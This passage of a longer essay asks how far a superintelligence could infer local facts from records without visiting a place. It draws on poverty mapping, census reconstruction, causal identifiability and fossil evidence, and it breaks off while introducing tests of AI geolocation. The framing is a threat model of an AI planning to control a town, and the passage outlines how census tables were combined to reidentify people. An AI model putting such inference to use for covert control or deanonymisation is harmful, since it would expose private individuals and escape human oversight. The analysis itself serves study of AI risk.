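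In eight months, AI systems went from almost complete failure to learning most of these environments efficiently. These results refute any claim made in March that language models couldn't learn in unfamiliar surroundings. But the environments are small, and their designers made sure a newcomer could work out the rules by acting. An AI in one of them can gather new data by pressing a button and watching what happens, while a reasoner with only a satellite photograph of the village can't gather any.

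### Regularities without facts

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) tests what computation can and can't supply without natural data. The experiment started with two small networks set to random values. One wrote short computer programs, and the other learned to predict what the programs would print. The program-writer earned rewards for output that extended what the predictor had recently been learning, so neither trivial patterns nor random noise was rewarded.

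The predictor was never trained on human text, pictures or speech, yet it became steadily better at predicting all of them as computation increased. It could also learn new tasks from examples. Given a series of sums, it began to add parts of the numbers correctly after about four examples and the rest after about eight. The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it isn't known whether the result holds at larger scales. The researchers also used real text and DNA to choose some of the training settings, so the training relied on a little outside information.

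To explain the improvement, Cowsik and colleagues split the data term of the scaling law in two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

D_u is the amount of universal structure available to the learner, such as copying and nesting, which appears in many kinds of data. D_c is the amount of contingent information, or facts that happen to be true of one particular world. Self-play increases D_u, so the last term keeps shrinking, but it doesn't change D_c, so the loss that depends on D_c remains however long the computer runs. The split is a proposed explanation that the experiment did not measure, but Cowsik and colleagues firmly conclude from it that facts about a particular world have to come from interaction with that world.

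In the spare key example, suppose an inefficient learner needs data on 10,000 villages to discover that the nearest household holds the key one time in four, and an efficient one needs 2,000. In a new village, both would give that household a probability of 25% and each of the other fifteen 5%. The entropy of the key's location is then 3.74 bits, compared with 4 bits for a reasoner that knows nothing about villages. The efficient learner reaches 3.74 bits with a fifth of the data, but both learners need evidence about the new village to reduce the entropy further.

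## Estimating an unmeasured place from measured ones

Statistical agencies often have to estimate conditions in places they haven't measured. A national survey may visit thirty households in one district and none in the next, but the government still wants a poverty rate for both. Statisticians use methods called small area estimation to produce these rates. A poverty rate is a matter of degree, unlike whether a house contains a spare key, but estimating either relies mostly on data from other places.

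### The Fay–Herriot model

The standard starting point is a model that Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published in 1979 to estimate income per head in American places with fewer than 1,000 people. The US Census Bureau adopted their method, as *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) recounts. The bureau's local estimates of income and poverty guide federal spending, more than $14 billion of it in 2013, according to *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Parker and Li, 2026).

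The model has two parts:

true value = prediction from known features + local deviation

survey result = true value + sampling error

The features might be a district's rainfall, its distance from a road and how brightly it shines at night. The model learns from all the surveyed districts how much each feature matters. The local deviation is whatever makes this district richer or poorer than others with the same features, such as a closed factory, and σ² is the variance of these deviations. The sampling error arises because the survey reached only some of the households. The best estimate is a weighted average:

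estimate = γ × survey result + (1 − γ) × prediction, where γ = σ² / (σ² + sampling variance)

This is Bayes' rule again, with the prediction as the centre of the prior.

Suppose local deviations have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the survey in one district has a standard error of 10 points. Then γ = 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2. If the features predict that 40% of households are poor and the survey finds 60%, the estimate is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44%. The expected squared error is γ times the sampling variance, or 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the typical error is √20 ≈ 4.5 points.

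| Survey in the district | Error of the survey alone | γ | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 5 |
| Small | 10 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Four times as large | 5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Without a local survey, the error is 5 points, however many other districts the agency has measured. Surveys elsewhere show how the features relate to poverty and how far districts usually deviate from the predicted rate. Ten thousand of them would make both estimates nearly exact, but they wouldn't show which way this district deviates. If the deviations follow a normal curve, the small local survey provides 0.16 bits of information about the district's poverty rate, and the larger one provides 0.5.

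The basic model treats the districts' deviations as independent, but real neighbours share roads, markets and droughts. If two deviations have a correlation of ρ, measuring one district exactly reduces the error in the estimate for the other from σ to σ√(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the error from 5 points to 4.3, and even a correlation of 0.9 would leave an error of 2.2 points.

### Whether better features can remove the deviation

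An optimist can reply that σ depends on which features the model has. Kawano and colleagues note that more flexible models explain more of the differences between places and so have a smaller σ². If a superintelligence noticed in the photographs that a factory's car park was always empty, it could include the factory's closure as a feature, and the closure would no longer be part of the deviation. Features that halved σ to 2.5 points would help more than the larger survey did, and nobody would have to visit the district.

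The deviation is by definition what a particular set of features misses, but this doesn't limit what a better set could explain. The best guide to how much a better set could explain is how much of the variation between places people have explained so far.

A model can also appear to have a small σ because it has fitted chance patterns in the places it learned from. The Somali National Bureau of Statistics' *District-Level Poverty Estimates in Somalia* (2025), written with the World Bank, shows how easily this could happen. Somalia held its last census in 1974, and its 2022 household survey reached only 48 of 74 districts. The statisticians collected 157 possible features, including drought records, crop areas and travel times. With more features than districts, they could have found a formula that matched every survey result exactly but was useless for the other 26 districts. They kept eleven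 features in their first model.

A better test is to compare the estimates with good data on places that the survey missed. *Small Area Estimation of Poverty in Four West African Countries* (Edochie, Newhouse and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test for Burkina Faso, where a recent census made it possible. The study estimated poverty in each commune from a household survey and satellite and similar data, then compared the results with estimates that used the census. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.88 in the 234 communes that the survey had visited and 0.46 in the 117 that it had not.

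Part of this gap arises because the census-based estimates drew on the same survey, which makes the two sets agree better where the survey went. But Edochie and colleagues also suggest that the unvisited communes were more remote and unlike the visited ones. A similar comparison in Mexico found a correlation of 0.7 in unvisited places, so the result varies between countries. A superintelligence reasoning from a distance should expect the same difficulty, since the places with the least data are seldom typical.

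### Poverty maps from satellites and phones

Poverty mapping is the field where researchers have worked hardest to replace local surveys with indirect evidence. They train a model on places where surveyors have recorded people's wealth, then apply it to places where they have only satellite images or phone records. The review *Poverty Mapping* (2026) calls these data imperfect proxies. Images show roads, buildings and lights at night, and phone records show whom people call and how far they travel, but neither shows what a household can afford.

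*Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) tested a satellite model on about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. Wealth was scored from 0 to 100 by household possessions and amenities, such as a television, a car or a flush toilet. The model's R² was 0.75, near the top of the range in recent work, meaning it explained three quarters of the variance between neighbourhoods. Since the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, the model's typical error was half that of guessing the continental average everywhere. For a normally distributed quantity, halving the standard deviation provides one bit of information.

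The uncertainty about any one neighbourhood is still large. The model's range had to be 28.7 points wide in the median case to contain the surveyed value 90% of the time. Around the average neighbourhood, a range of that width runs from homes with basic floors and few durable goods to homes with televisions and refrigerators, and it includes about 40% of the neighbourhoods in the data. When Pettersson and colleagues used the model's single best guesses to classify neighbourhoods as above or below a poverty line of 20 points, they misclassified 20% of those below the line and 13% of those above it.

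Part of this error comes from the survey data. Each surveyed value is based on only a few dozen households. To protect privacy, the survey organisers also randomly shift the published locations by up to 2 km in towns and 10 km in the countryside, as Pettersson and Daoud (2025) explain in *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping*. Even a reasoner that knew every neighbourhood's true wealth would not match the recorded figures exactly, so information missing from the images accounts for less than the full 28.7 points.

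Accuracy usually falls when the question becomes more local. In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) checked how well maps of ten countries ranked places from poorest to richest. For whole countries, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings ranged from 0.71 to 0.83. It ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 among urban places alone, and from 0.40 to 0.82 among rural places. In every country, at least one of these two correlations was substantially lower than the national one. They think much of the national accuracy comes from distinguishing urban places from rural ones, which is easy to do from above and correlates with wealth in most places.

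Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) added the call records of two mobile operators in Sri Lanka in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*. They trained models to find the country's poorest places, as measured by an index of household assets and living conditions from the 2012 census. Sri Lanka has 331 large divisions, which contain 13,985 smaller ones. The table shows the share of the poorest places that one of their models found.

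| Data | 25 poorest larger divisions | 100 poorest small divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records | 67% | 34% |
| Satellite and map data | 69% | 44% |
| Both, plus features a neural network drew from images | 86% | 55% |

The last row supports the optimistic view, because with richer data the model found many places that had been missed using phone records or satellite data alone. Even so, it missed nearly half of the 100 poorest small divisions. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, since 25 and 100 are different shares of their totals. The census index is also an imperfect measure of hardship, since it identifies only 17 of the 25 larger divisions that are poorest by consumption.

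Results varied much more when a whole region was new to the model. Algama and colleagues trained it on eight of the nine provinces at a time and used it to identify the poorest quarter of small divisions in the ninth. It found 94% of them in Western Province and 46% in Northern Province, where random guessing would find 25%. The north's history of conflict and its phone coverage may explain the lower figure, but the study didn't test either.

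Measured neighbours helped only a little. When the researchers picked the test divisions at random, so that many had close neighbours in the training data, the model found 87% of the poorest quarter. When they held back whole groups of neighbouring divisions, it still found 83%.

### The pull towards the average

Models of this kind underestimate the differences between places. Suppose a model has been trained on images of thousands of neighbourhoods with a wealth score of about 70 and only one with a score of 80. Given an image of another neighbourhood like that one, it will predict a score closer to 70. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) measured this effect in Africa in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*. Where true wealth differed by 10 points, the predictions differed by 7.9 on average, so the models overestimated the wealth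 of poor places and underestimated that of rich ones.

Hedging of this kind reduces the average error, for the same reason that the Fay–Herriot estimate gave a noisy survey a weight of only 0.2. An analyst can undo the pull toward the centre by dividing each prediction's distance from the centre by 0.79, but this also makes the random errors 27% larger. Those errors largely cancel in an average over many places. A more refined correction in the same study almost eliminated the pull for regional averages that covered at least 100 surveyed neighbourhoods. With a single village, there are no other errors to cancel against, and rescaling the prediction adds no information about the village.

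Statisticians may set aside survey data from a place that looks exceptional, as they did in Somalia. In the district of Garbahaarey, the survey reached 24 households and found 5% poverty, while in three of the region's four other surveyed districts it found 66% or more. The model's first estimate for Garbahaarey was 10%. The Somali National Bureau of Statistics judged this figure and those for two other districts unrealistically low. The statisticians tried three ways of adjusting the estimates, none of which changed them much, and then treated all three districts as if nobody had surveyed them. Garbahaarey's estimate rose to 49%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 62%.

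The bureau may well have been right, because 24 households in two locations are weak evidence. But if Garbahaarey is an exception, the procedure discarded the only direct evidence of it. A larger survey of Garbahaarey, but not further analysis of the other 73 districts, could settle the question.

In Sri Lanka, too, errors were 10.8% larger in the third of small divisions that differed most from their neighbours than in the third that differed least. Algama and colleagues added features that described how each division's satellite data differed from its surroundings, but the share of the poorest quarter that the model found rose by less than 0.2 percentage points.

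### AlphaEarth and other recent work

Since 2025 several teams have used AlphaEarth, a Google model that condenses satellite data about a place into 64 numbers. Pettersson and Daoud used those numbers to train a model to predict wealth in 25 African countries, and tested it on surveys excluded from its training. The R² was 0.55, rising to 0.57 when the model also used information from nearby settlements. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues reached a higher R² of 0.75 with sequences of full images, though the two tests differ.

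Some local conditions are much easier to predict from satellite data than others. *Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space* (2026) used AlphaEarth to predict conditions in the neighbourhoods of six American metropolitan areas. The average R² was 0.59 for measures of health, 0.44 for income, 0.42 for crime and 0.16 for the share of people who cycle.

*AEF-Econ* (2026) reviews other studies and finds that AlphaEarth on its own does far worse on social and economic questions than on physical ones. One team could estimate population in 18 cities with useful accuracy only after adding points of interest (mapped places such as shops and schools). Another team looked for slums in 12 cities and had poor results.

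*AlphaEarth Satellite Embeddings for Modelling Climate Sensitive Diseases Towards Global Health Resilience* (2026) gives a fairly direct measure of how much AlphaEarth adds to the features researchers already had for predicting respiratory infections among children in 11 low- and middle-income countries. The R² was 0.157 with air pollution and other known factors and 0.206 after adding AlphaEarth, so the unexplained standard deviation fell by about 3%. Some of the remaining variation comes from chance in small surveys, which no feature could predict.

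A superintelligence would probably explain more of the variation than these models do from the same images, just as neural networks found more in retina photographs than doctors had. But the gains from better use of satellite data have been modest so far, and the largest improvement described here came in Sri Lanka, where the researchers also added a different kind of data. This suggests that an AI with access to many sources would infer more than one that is only very good at interpreting photographs.

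### Why the weather is easier to reconstruct

Weather centres fill gaps in their data far more successfully. Several times a day they estimate the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity of the whole atmosphere, although most of it has no instrument nearby. They combine a physical model of the atmosphere with readings from ground stations, balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites, which are scattered unevenly in space and time. This is called data assimilation.

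A centre begins with a forecast that it made a few hours earlier. It then looks for the starting state of the atmosphere from which the model's course over the next several hours passes closest to all the readings, without departing from the forecast more than the forecast's usual errors justify. For a single quantity x, the centre chooses the starting value that minimises

(x − forecast)² / forecast variance + Σ (reading − model's value at that time, starting from x)² / reading variance

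where the sum runs over all the readings. The model then carries the chosen state forward to produce the next forecast, and the cycle begins again. With one reading taken at the start, the answer is the Fay–Herriot average, with the forecast in place of the prediction from features.

The model improves its estimates for unmeasured places by connecting them with measured ones. Suppose an island station finds at dawn that the air is two degrees warmer than forecast, and the wind is blowing east at 50 km an hour. By noon that air is 300 km out to sea, where there is no thermometer. The model carries the correction along with the air and raises its noon temperature estimate there. The forecast error at the island at dawn and the error over the ocean at noon are strongly correlated (ρ in the earlier formula is close to 1), so measuring one place removes most of the uncertainty about the other.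 Readings of one quantity are also evidence about others. For example, pressure readings help the model estimate wind, because differences in pressure drive it.

This works because physicists knew the equations before anyone took today's readings, and the equations are the same over every ocean. But the reconstruction describes averages over boxes that are typically several kilometres wide or more, so it won't show a gust in one street. Small errors also grow, as in any chaotic system, so the estimate would drift away from the real atmosphere if the readings stopped.

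No comparable equations exist for a town's loyalties or habits. Physical laws connect a short list of the air's properties at each point with what happens next, but nobody knows which properties of a town would determine whom its people will support next month. The list might have to include friendships, debts, old quarrels and what somebody said in the market yesterday. Towns have no equivalent of the rule that air leaving one box must enter another, since a shopkeeper can change sides without the neighbours doing so. How strongly people influence one another may also differ from town to town, so a model would have to learn it partly from data on each town.

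Some social quantities obey simple rules. A town's population equals last year's population plus births and arrivals, minus deaths and departures, so good records of these can keep an old census up to date for years. This rule doesn't cover what the residents believe. Pollsters who estimate the vote in each constituency usually work more like Fay and Herriot. They combine a national poll with each constituency's mix of ages and education, which also leaves local deviations unexplained.

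A superintelligence might discover much better laws of how opinions spread than social scientists have, but it would still need readings to start from. A weather model that runs for months without readings can show a region's climate, the range of weather usual there, but not whether it is raining now. An equally good model of opinion, with no readings from a town or from people connected with it, would give only the range of loyalties usual in towns of that kind.

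## When several local situations fit the same records

Two towns of the same kind may leave identical records, although one would accept a new ruler and the other would resist. Sceptics can turn cases like this into a general argument:

1. Many local facts leave no distinct trace in any record.
2. If two situations would produce the same records, no amount of reasoning can tell them apart.
3. Some of these facts decide whether a plan works.
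4. Therefore a superintelligence that has only records would have to guess some of the facts its plan depends on.

The second premise follows from Bayes' rule, because records that are equally probable in both situations don't change the prior odds. But the records have to match in every detail. If the key-holder's footsteps make a few pixels of a photograph slightly browner, a careful enough reasoner could use the difference as evidence.

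When several local situations fit the same records, a reasoner has to guess between them, but its guess can still be reliable. If it has learned that people nearly always keep pump-house keys indoors, it will guess that a particular key is indoors and will rarely be wrong. Most of the dispute is therefore about how many local facts leave no trace in the records, and whether a plan would depend on them.

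### Data, computation and identifiability

A reasoner may fail to find a fact because it has too little data, too little computing power, or data of a kind that could never settle the question. If a meter on the village pump records daily water use, one day's reading is a poor guide to the average, but a year of readings would give a good estimate. If the village encrypts the readings with a short key that it reuses, people may have enough messages to identify the key but too little computing power to find it, while a superintelligence could succeed.

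Now suppose the reasoner wants to know how much water the household at number 7 draws. Sixteen households could divide a total of 900 litres in many ways. This household's share is not identifiable from the totals, meaning that even an unlimited number of them would not determine it. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) separates such identification problems from the imprecision of small samples, which larger samples reduce. Manski thinks identification problems are often the main difficulty in empirical research.

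Whether a quantity is identifiable depends on what other data the reasoner has and what it assumes. If a postal record shows that the household at number 7 goes away every August, and the daily total falls from 900 litres to 840 that month, the household probably draws about 60 litres a day. This inference assumes that nobody else changes their habits in August.

### What a district's totals allow

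Elections raise the same problem. Because ballots are secret, an analyst may know how a district voted and which groups live there without knowing how each group voted. Social scientists use the term "ecological inference" for attempts to learn about individuals from such totals.

Suppose that 40% of a district belongs to group A and 50% of the district supports a measure. The supporters could be all of A and a sixth of everyone else, or none of A and five sixths of everyone else. Support within A could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%. If 80% of the district supports the measure, people outside A can account for at most 60 of those 80 percentage points. The other 20 must come from A, so at least half of A supports it.

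In general, if g is the group's share of the district and s is the share of the district that supports the measure,

lowest possible support within the group = (s − (1 − g)) / g, or 0 if this is negative

highest possible support within the group = s / g, or 1 if this is more than 1

Otis Duncan and Beverly Davis published this method of bounds in 1953. The totals in the example count everybody, so the width of the range does not come from sampling error, and counting again would not narrow it.

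Totals for smaller areas can narrow it. Suppose the district in which half the people support the measure has 1,000 residents and consists of two precincts:

| | Members of A | Others | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| North precinct | 350 | 150 | 350 |
| South precinct | 50 | 450 | 150 |
| Whole district | 400 | 600 | 500 |

In the north, the others can account for at most 150 of the 350 supporters, so at least 200 supporters belong to A. Support within A across the district is therefore at least 200 out of 400, and the range shrinks from 0–100% to 50–100%.

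To get a single figure, the analyst has to assume something. One common assumption is that each group supports the measure at the same rate everywhere. If x is the rate within A and y the rate among the others, the precincts give two equations:

0.7x + 0.3y = 0.7

0.1x + 0.9y = 0.3

The solution is x = 90% and y ≈ 23%. But the totals would be the same if 200 members of A in the north and none in the south supported the measure, which would put support in A at 50%. The 90% figure depends on the assumption that people in the two precincts behave alike, which can't be checked from the totals.

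Manski argues that, in general, weak assumptions give a range and narrower answers require stronger assumptions. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*, he calls one consequence of this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the more an analyst has to assume to reach a conclusion, the less reason others have to believe it. Many researchers choose the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, though Manski knows of no serious reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Solomonoff induction rests on the view that they are. Its supporters can point to the success of simple laws, but later observations can test the predictions of those laws. In the two precincts, "everyone in A behaves alike" is the simpler hypothesis, and more counts of the same kind could not show that it was false.

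Analysts can test their assumptions in places where they know the truth. In *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, Jiang, King and colleagues (2018) collected 459 datasets with known answers from fields such as public health and political science. Where the data met the conditions they had set, their assumptions narrowed the Duncan–Davis range by about 45% on average, and the narrower range still contained the true value more than 97% of the time. This is good evidence that general regularities can provide information about a district that nobody has surveyed.

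Other assumptions have worked less well. In *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model* (2024), the range barely narrowed under the assumption that the outcome only rises or only falls as another quantity increases. The totals were also inconsistent with an assumption that individual behaviour was uniform. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) proposes a more cautious method that requires assuming the direction of certain relationships but not their size. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) recommends routinely checking how much the answers change when the assumptions are somewhat wrong.

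A superintelligence would probably be much better than a political scientist at judging which assumptions hold in which districts. It would learn this from districts where it could check the true conditions, so its estimates for other districts could be wrong in the same way as the poverty estimates for unvisited communes.

### From watching to intervening

Someone making a plan often needs to predict the effect of an action that nobody there has taken before. Suppose a village warden raises a red flag beside the bridge whenever the river floods, which is one day in ten. For years, the records show the market empty on every day with a flag and busy on every other day. The traders may stay home because they see the flag, or because they see the river, in which case the flag makes no difference.

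Both explanations give the same probability for what an observer sees:

P(market empty | flag up) = 100%

They disagree about what would happen if somebody raised the flag regardless of the river, which researchers write as do(flag up):

P(market empty | do(flag up)) = 100% if the traders watch the flag, and 10% if they watch the river

To clear the market on a dry day, a reasoner would need to know which explanation is true, and another century of the same records would not help it find out.

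The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three layers, which correspond to seeing, doing, and imagining what would have happened if things had gone differently. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that data from one layer almost always leave questions at a higher layer undecided. "Almost always" here means that exceptions exist, but a system of causes drawn at random would have zero probability of being one. Bareinboim and colleagues add that no amount of computing time, memory or data from the lower layer would settle these questions.

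The gap can also be large. For one family of systems, *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that the information still missing after unlimited observation grows with the square of the number of variables, so doubling the variables leaves about four times as much unknown. A model can also fit the observations perfectly and be wrong about the causes. According to *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021), for almost any system, some neural network reproduces everything an observer would see but gives wrong answers about interventions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) discusses a similar problem in which two models match everything that has happened to one individual but predict different results from an intervention.

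Hospital records, for example, reflect both a patient's physiology and the way the hospital delivers care. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) proves that, in its model of such records, the observed data do not determine how outcomes at each hospital depend on the patients' underlying physiology. An analyst therefore cannot tell from those data alone whether the same biological mechanism operates in every hospital.

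The theorem shows that observation leaves some questions about interventions open, but not that it leaves all of them open. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) states that, without assumptions, observations never determine the effects of every possible intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues devote much of their work to filling this gap with partial knowledge of the causes. For example, if the reasoner knows that traders set out before dawn from farms on the far side of a hill, it can rule out that they look at the flag first. In parts of physics, scientists know the mechanisms themselves and can calculate what an intervention would do.

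Human records also describe many interventions, including experiments, accidents and pranks. A letter about the day a child raised the flag in sunshine would settle the question of the market. Unlike someone who has only watched, an AI trained on such records would know a great deal about what usually happens when people intervene, though it could still be wrong about a mechanism peculiar to one village.

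These results bear on whether plans depend on facts that leave no trace. A fact that could ruin a plan may not have had its effects yet, which weakens the optimistic argument that any such fact must have effects that leave evidence. A bridge with a cracked bolt may carry bicycles for years exactly as a sound one does, and the crack matters only when somebody drives a lorry across. If nobody has inspected the bolt, the records of daily traffic fit both cases. The sceptics' premises are most plausible for plans that put a new kind of strain on a place.

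### Traces of past events

Past events are often easier to infer because they have had time to leave evidence. In *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, the philosopher Carol Cleland (2002) argues that most past events leave many separate traces, and that a surprisingly small selection of them is enough to infer what happened. For example, someone can work out that a baseball broke a window without having every piece of glass. A criminal who wanted to hide all evidence of a crime would have to separately remove footprints, fingerprints, flakes of skin and disturbed dust.

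Causes determine their effects much less fully than effects determine their causes. A short circuit may start a fire, but only if something flammable is nearby and no sprinkler stops it. Cleland, following the philosopher David Lewis, calls this difference between past and future the asymmetry of overdetermination.

A single event can leave many redundant traces. The asteroid that struck the Earth about 65 million years ago left a layer of the metal iridium, shocked quartz, tiny glass droplets, and large deposits of soot and ash. Cleland argues that scientists would have had excellent grounds to infer the impact even without the iridium. She also allows that some traces may be too small, scattered or complicated for any human to decode. A superintelligence might decode them, which supports the optimists' case.

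Yet a trace can exist in the world without appearing in the records. Anyone who enters the bedroom or has a picture of it can use the glass on the floor as evidence, but a superintelligence that has only a map of the town and a list of its residents cannot. Cleland's argument gives good reason to expect that a visitor, or a drone with a camera, could find out what happened, but less reason to expect that someone could work it out from files compiled for other purposes.

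Cleland accepts that traces fade and may disappear. Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, explain when this must happen. They consider a system that moves at random between a finite number of states, where the chances of each move depend only on the present state and stay the same over time. The system can eventually get from any state to any other, and it does not run through its states in a fixed cycle. The mutual information between such a system's past and its present falls towards zero exponentially fast.

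Suppose the spare key is in one of two houses, and each month there is a 10% chance that it moves to the other one. After t months, the probability that it is in the house where it started is ½ + ½ × 0.8^t. If the key was equally likely to start in either house, the information that its old location gives about its present one is:

| Time since the record | Probability that the key is in the recorded house | Information about where it is now |
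|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 6 months | 63% | 0.05 bits |
| 12 months | 53% | 0.003 bits |

The same figures apply to someone who sees the key today and wants to know where it was. Perfectly reliable minutes of a council meeting give almost no information about where the key is a year later.

The theorem covers only systems that meet its conditions, and Sober and Steel describe some that do not. In a population where individuals have trait A or trait B and no mutations occur, chance eventually leaves everyone with the same trait, and the population then stays that way. If everyone has A today, that favours the hypothesis that everyone had A at some earlier time by at least 20 to 1 over the hypothesis that only 5% did, however long ago that time was. Some local changes are similarly permanent. A demolished bridge will not come back by chance, so an old report of the demolition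 remains useful.

Copies can also offset the loss of information. One lineage may retain little information about a distant ancestor, but Sober and Steel show that a hundred living descendants can together retain more about that ancestor than about a more recent one. Similarly, several people in a village may have photographed the same wedding or mentioned the same quarrel in letters, and their records may not all lose the same details.

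A trace is also weaker evidence if it could easily have arisen another way. Sober and Steel recall Darwin's remark that useful features are poor evidence of ancestry. Whales and fish both have fins because fins are good for swimming. Similarly, a lock on the pump house is weak evidence about the village's past, since most villages would fit one anyway. A local custom with no practical use could be much stronger evidence.

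### A lost bet about dinosaurs

In 2005 and 2007, the philosopher Derek Turner used dinosaur colours as an example of something scientists would probably never know. He called such cases "local underdetermination", meaning that two rival hypotheses fit the available evidence equally well, neither is simpler or explains more, and background knowledge gives some reason to think that no future evidence will decide between them. *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs* (Turner, 2015) examines how his prediction went wrong.

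For decades, scientists made the seemingly reasonable assumption that pigments hardly ever survive fossilisation, according to Scientific American's *Fossil Pigments Reveal the True Colors of Dinosaurs*. They had known of fossil feathers since 1861, but before Jakob Vinther nobody had thought to look in them for melanosomes, tiny structures that contain pigment. In 2008 Vinther and colleagues showed that fossil feathers can preserve melanosomes. The shape and packing of melanosomes correlate with colour in living birds, and by 2010 another team had used this correlation to infer that the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx* had chestnut or reddish-brown stripes on its tail.

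The evidence that people had examined did not determine the colours, but the fossils contained more evidence. Sceptics about superintelligence risk the same mistake when they call a local fact unknowable because nobody has found a clue to it. Turner distinguishes betting that scientists will not answer a question with current methods from betting that they will not answer it with any method. Before 2008, the first bet would have been safe for the colours. An argument that a superintelligence could not infer a local fact has to support the second.

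In Turner's view, one success does not show that most questions about the past can be answered from fossils, and each success tends to raise more detailed questions, such as what colour the animal's hatchlings were. He still thinks it is safe to bet that, whatever methods scientists invent, nobody will find out whether it rained on a particular spot 3,000 years ago, or exactly how many tyrannosaurs were alive when the asteroid struck. Too few animals become fossils for the fossil record to contain that number.

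Turner observes that the safest bets typically concern fine-grained particulars. Local conditions are such particulars, but usually far more recent ones. Currie (2021) notes in *Stepping forwards by looking back* that the debate over historical science has concentrated on the loss of information over geological time. A town has had much less time to lose its traces, and its residents' cameras, telephones and bank accounts may preserve some of them. The sceptics' first premise is secure for last night's conversation in an empty field, but much less so for a card purchase.

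### Combining separate records

Records that each fit many situations may together fit only one. Suppose one record shows that the key-holder lives in one of the eight houses north of the road, and another shows that the key-holder is retired. Four households include someone retired, and two of those are north of the road. If a third record mentions the key-holder's dog, and only one of those two households has a dog, a reasoner can identify which household has the key.

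Two records can together settle a question even when neither helps on its own. Someone who has only a message encrypted with a one-time pad, or only the key, learns nothing about the message's contents, but someone with both can read it. Checking each record separately therefore cannot show that a fact cannot be inferred from the records combined.

The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 U.S. census, many of them for individual blocks, the smallest areas on its maps. It treated individual records as confidential and assumed that combining them in tables would protect them. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested that assumption by trying to rebuild the records from the tables.

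In the simplest case, a block in Yankton, South Dakota, had one resident. One table showed that this person was White, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. Anyone could combine the tables into a full description that no single table contained.

A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, four White and twelve Black. One table showed only one man aged 67 to 69, and a table restricted to White residents also showed one man of that age. An attacker who knew that a 68-year-old man lived there could learn that his census record listed him as White. By applying all the tables in this way, Abowd and colleagues proved that only one list of 16 people was consistent with the tables.

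Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, disputed the bureau's earlier claims, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fitted the published tables. Finding one that fitted therefore proved little unless the bureau could show that it was the only one. Abowd and colleagues responded by calculating, for each block, the largest share of records that could differ between any two reconstructions. Where that share is zero, only one reconstruction is possible, and an attacker can confirm this without seeing any confidential data.

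The answer was zero in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. Across the country, at most 20.1% of records could differ in any detail from the confidential ones, when age is grouped as in the block tables. The tables gave exact counts by sex and age group, so only race and ethnicity remained uncertain.

The calculation used 34 sets of tables. An earlier version without two of the tables on race found a unique solution for only 82.9 million people. Adding those two gave a unique solution for another 14.3 million, although neither table contained names. Much of the work needs little intelligence. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), a critique of the bureau's privacy policy, shows that a few tables and simple arithmetic are enough for most blocks.

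Before making the tables, the bureau had swapped some households' records between places, so even a perfect reconstruction recovers the altered file and not necessarily the original answers. The swapping protected people less than the bureau had hoped. Abowd and colleagues found that, within the perfectly reconstructed blocks, an attacker with an outside source of names could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people with 95% accuracy. These people were vulnerable because they were unique in their blocks and differed from the block's most common race and ethnicity. For the 2020 census, the bureau adopted differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to the statistics.

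In the blocks where more than one list of residents fits, Muralidhar's objection still partly holds. A better attacker could use more of the 180 published sets of tables, including those on households, which Abowd and colleagues left out. It could also estimate which list was most likely, which they did not try to do. If two lists still fitted every table, it would have to rely on what is usual in similar blocks. The census never asked who keeps the spare key to a pump house, so even a complete reconstruction would help only to the extent that age, sex, race or ethnicity made one resident more likely than another to keep it.

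## Tests of AI at locating and identifying people from fragments

The census attackers worked from numbers the bureau had already arranged in tables. Photographs and online posts are messier, and until recently only skilled people could learn much from them. Since 2025, several groups have tested how well AI models can use such fragments to work out where a picture was taken, where somebody lives, or which accounts belong to the same person. The testers already know the correct answers, so they can measure the models' errors.

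### Six pictures

In one of the first trials, an informal one in 2025, the writer Scott Alexander gave six pictures to o3, then OpenAI's latest model. He described the results in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*. GeoGuessr is an online game in which players guess where a Google Street View picture was taken. The first picture came from Street View, and the other five were old personal photographs that were not available online. To prevent cheating, Alexander re-saved them all as screenshots, which removed any hidden location data, and flipped them left to right.

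| Picture | True location | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
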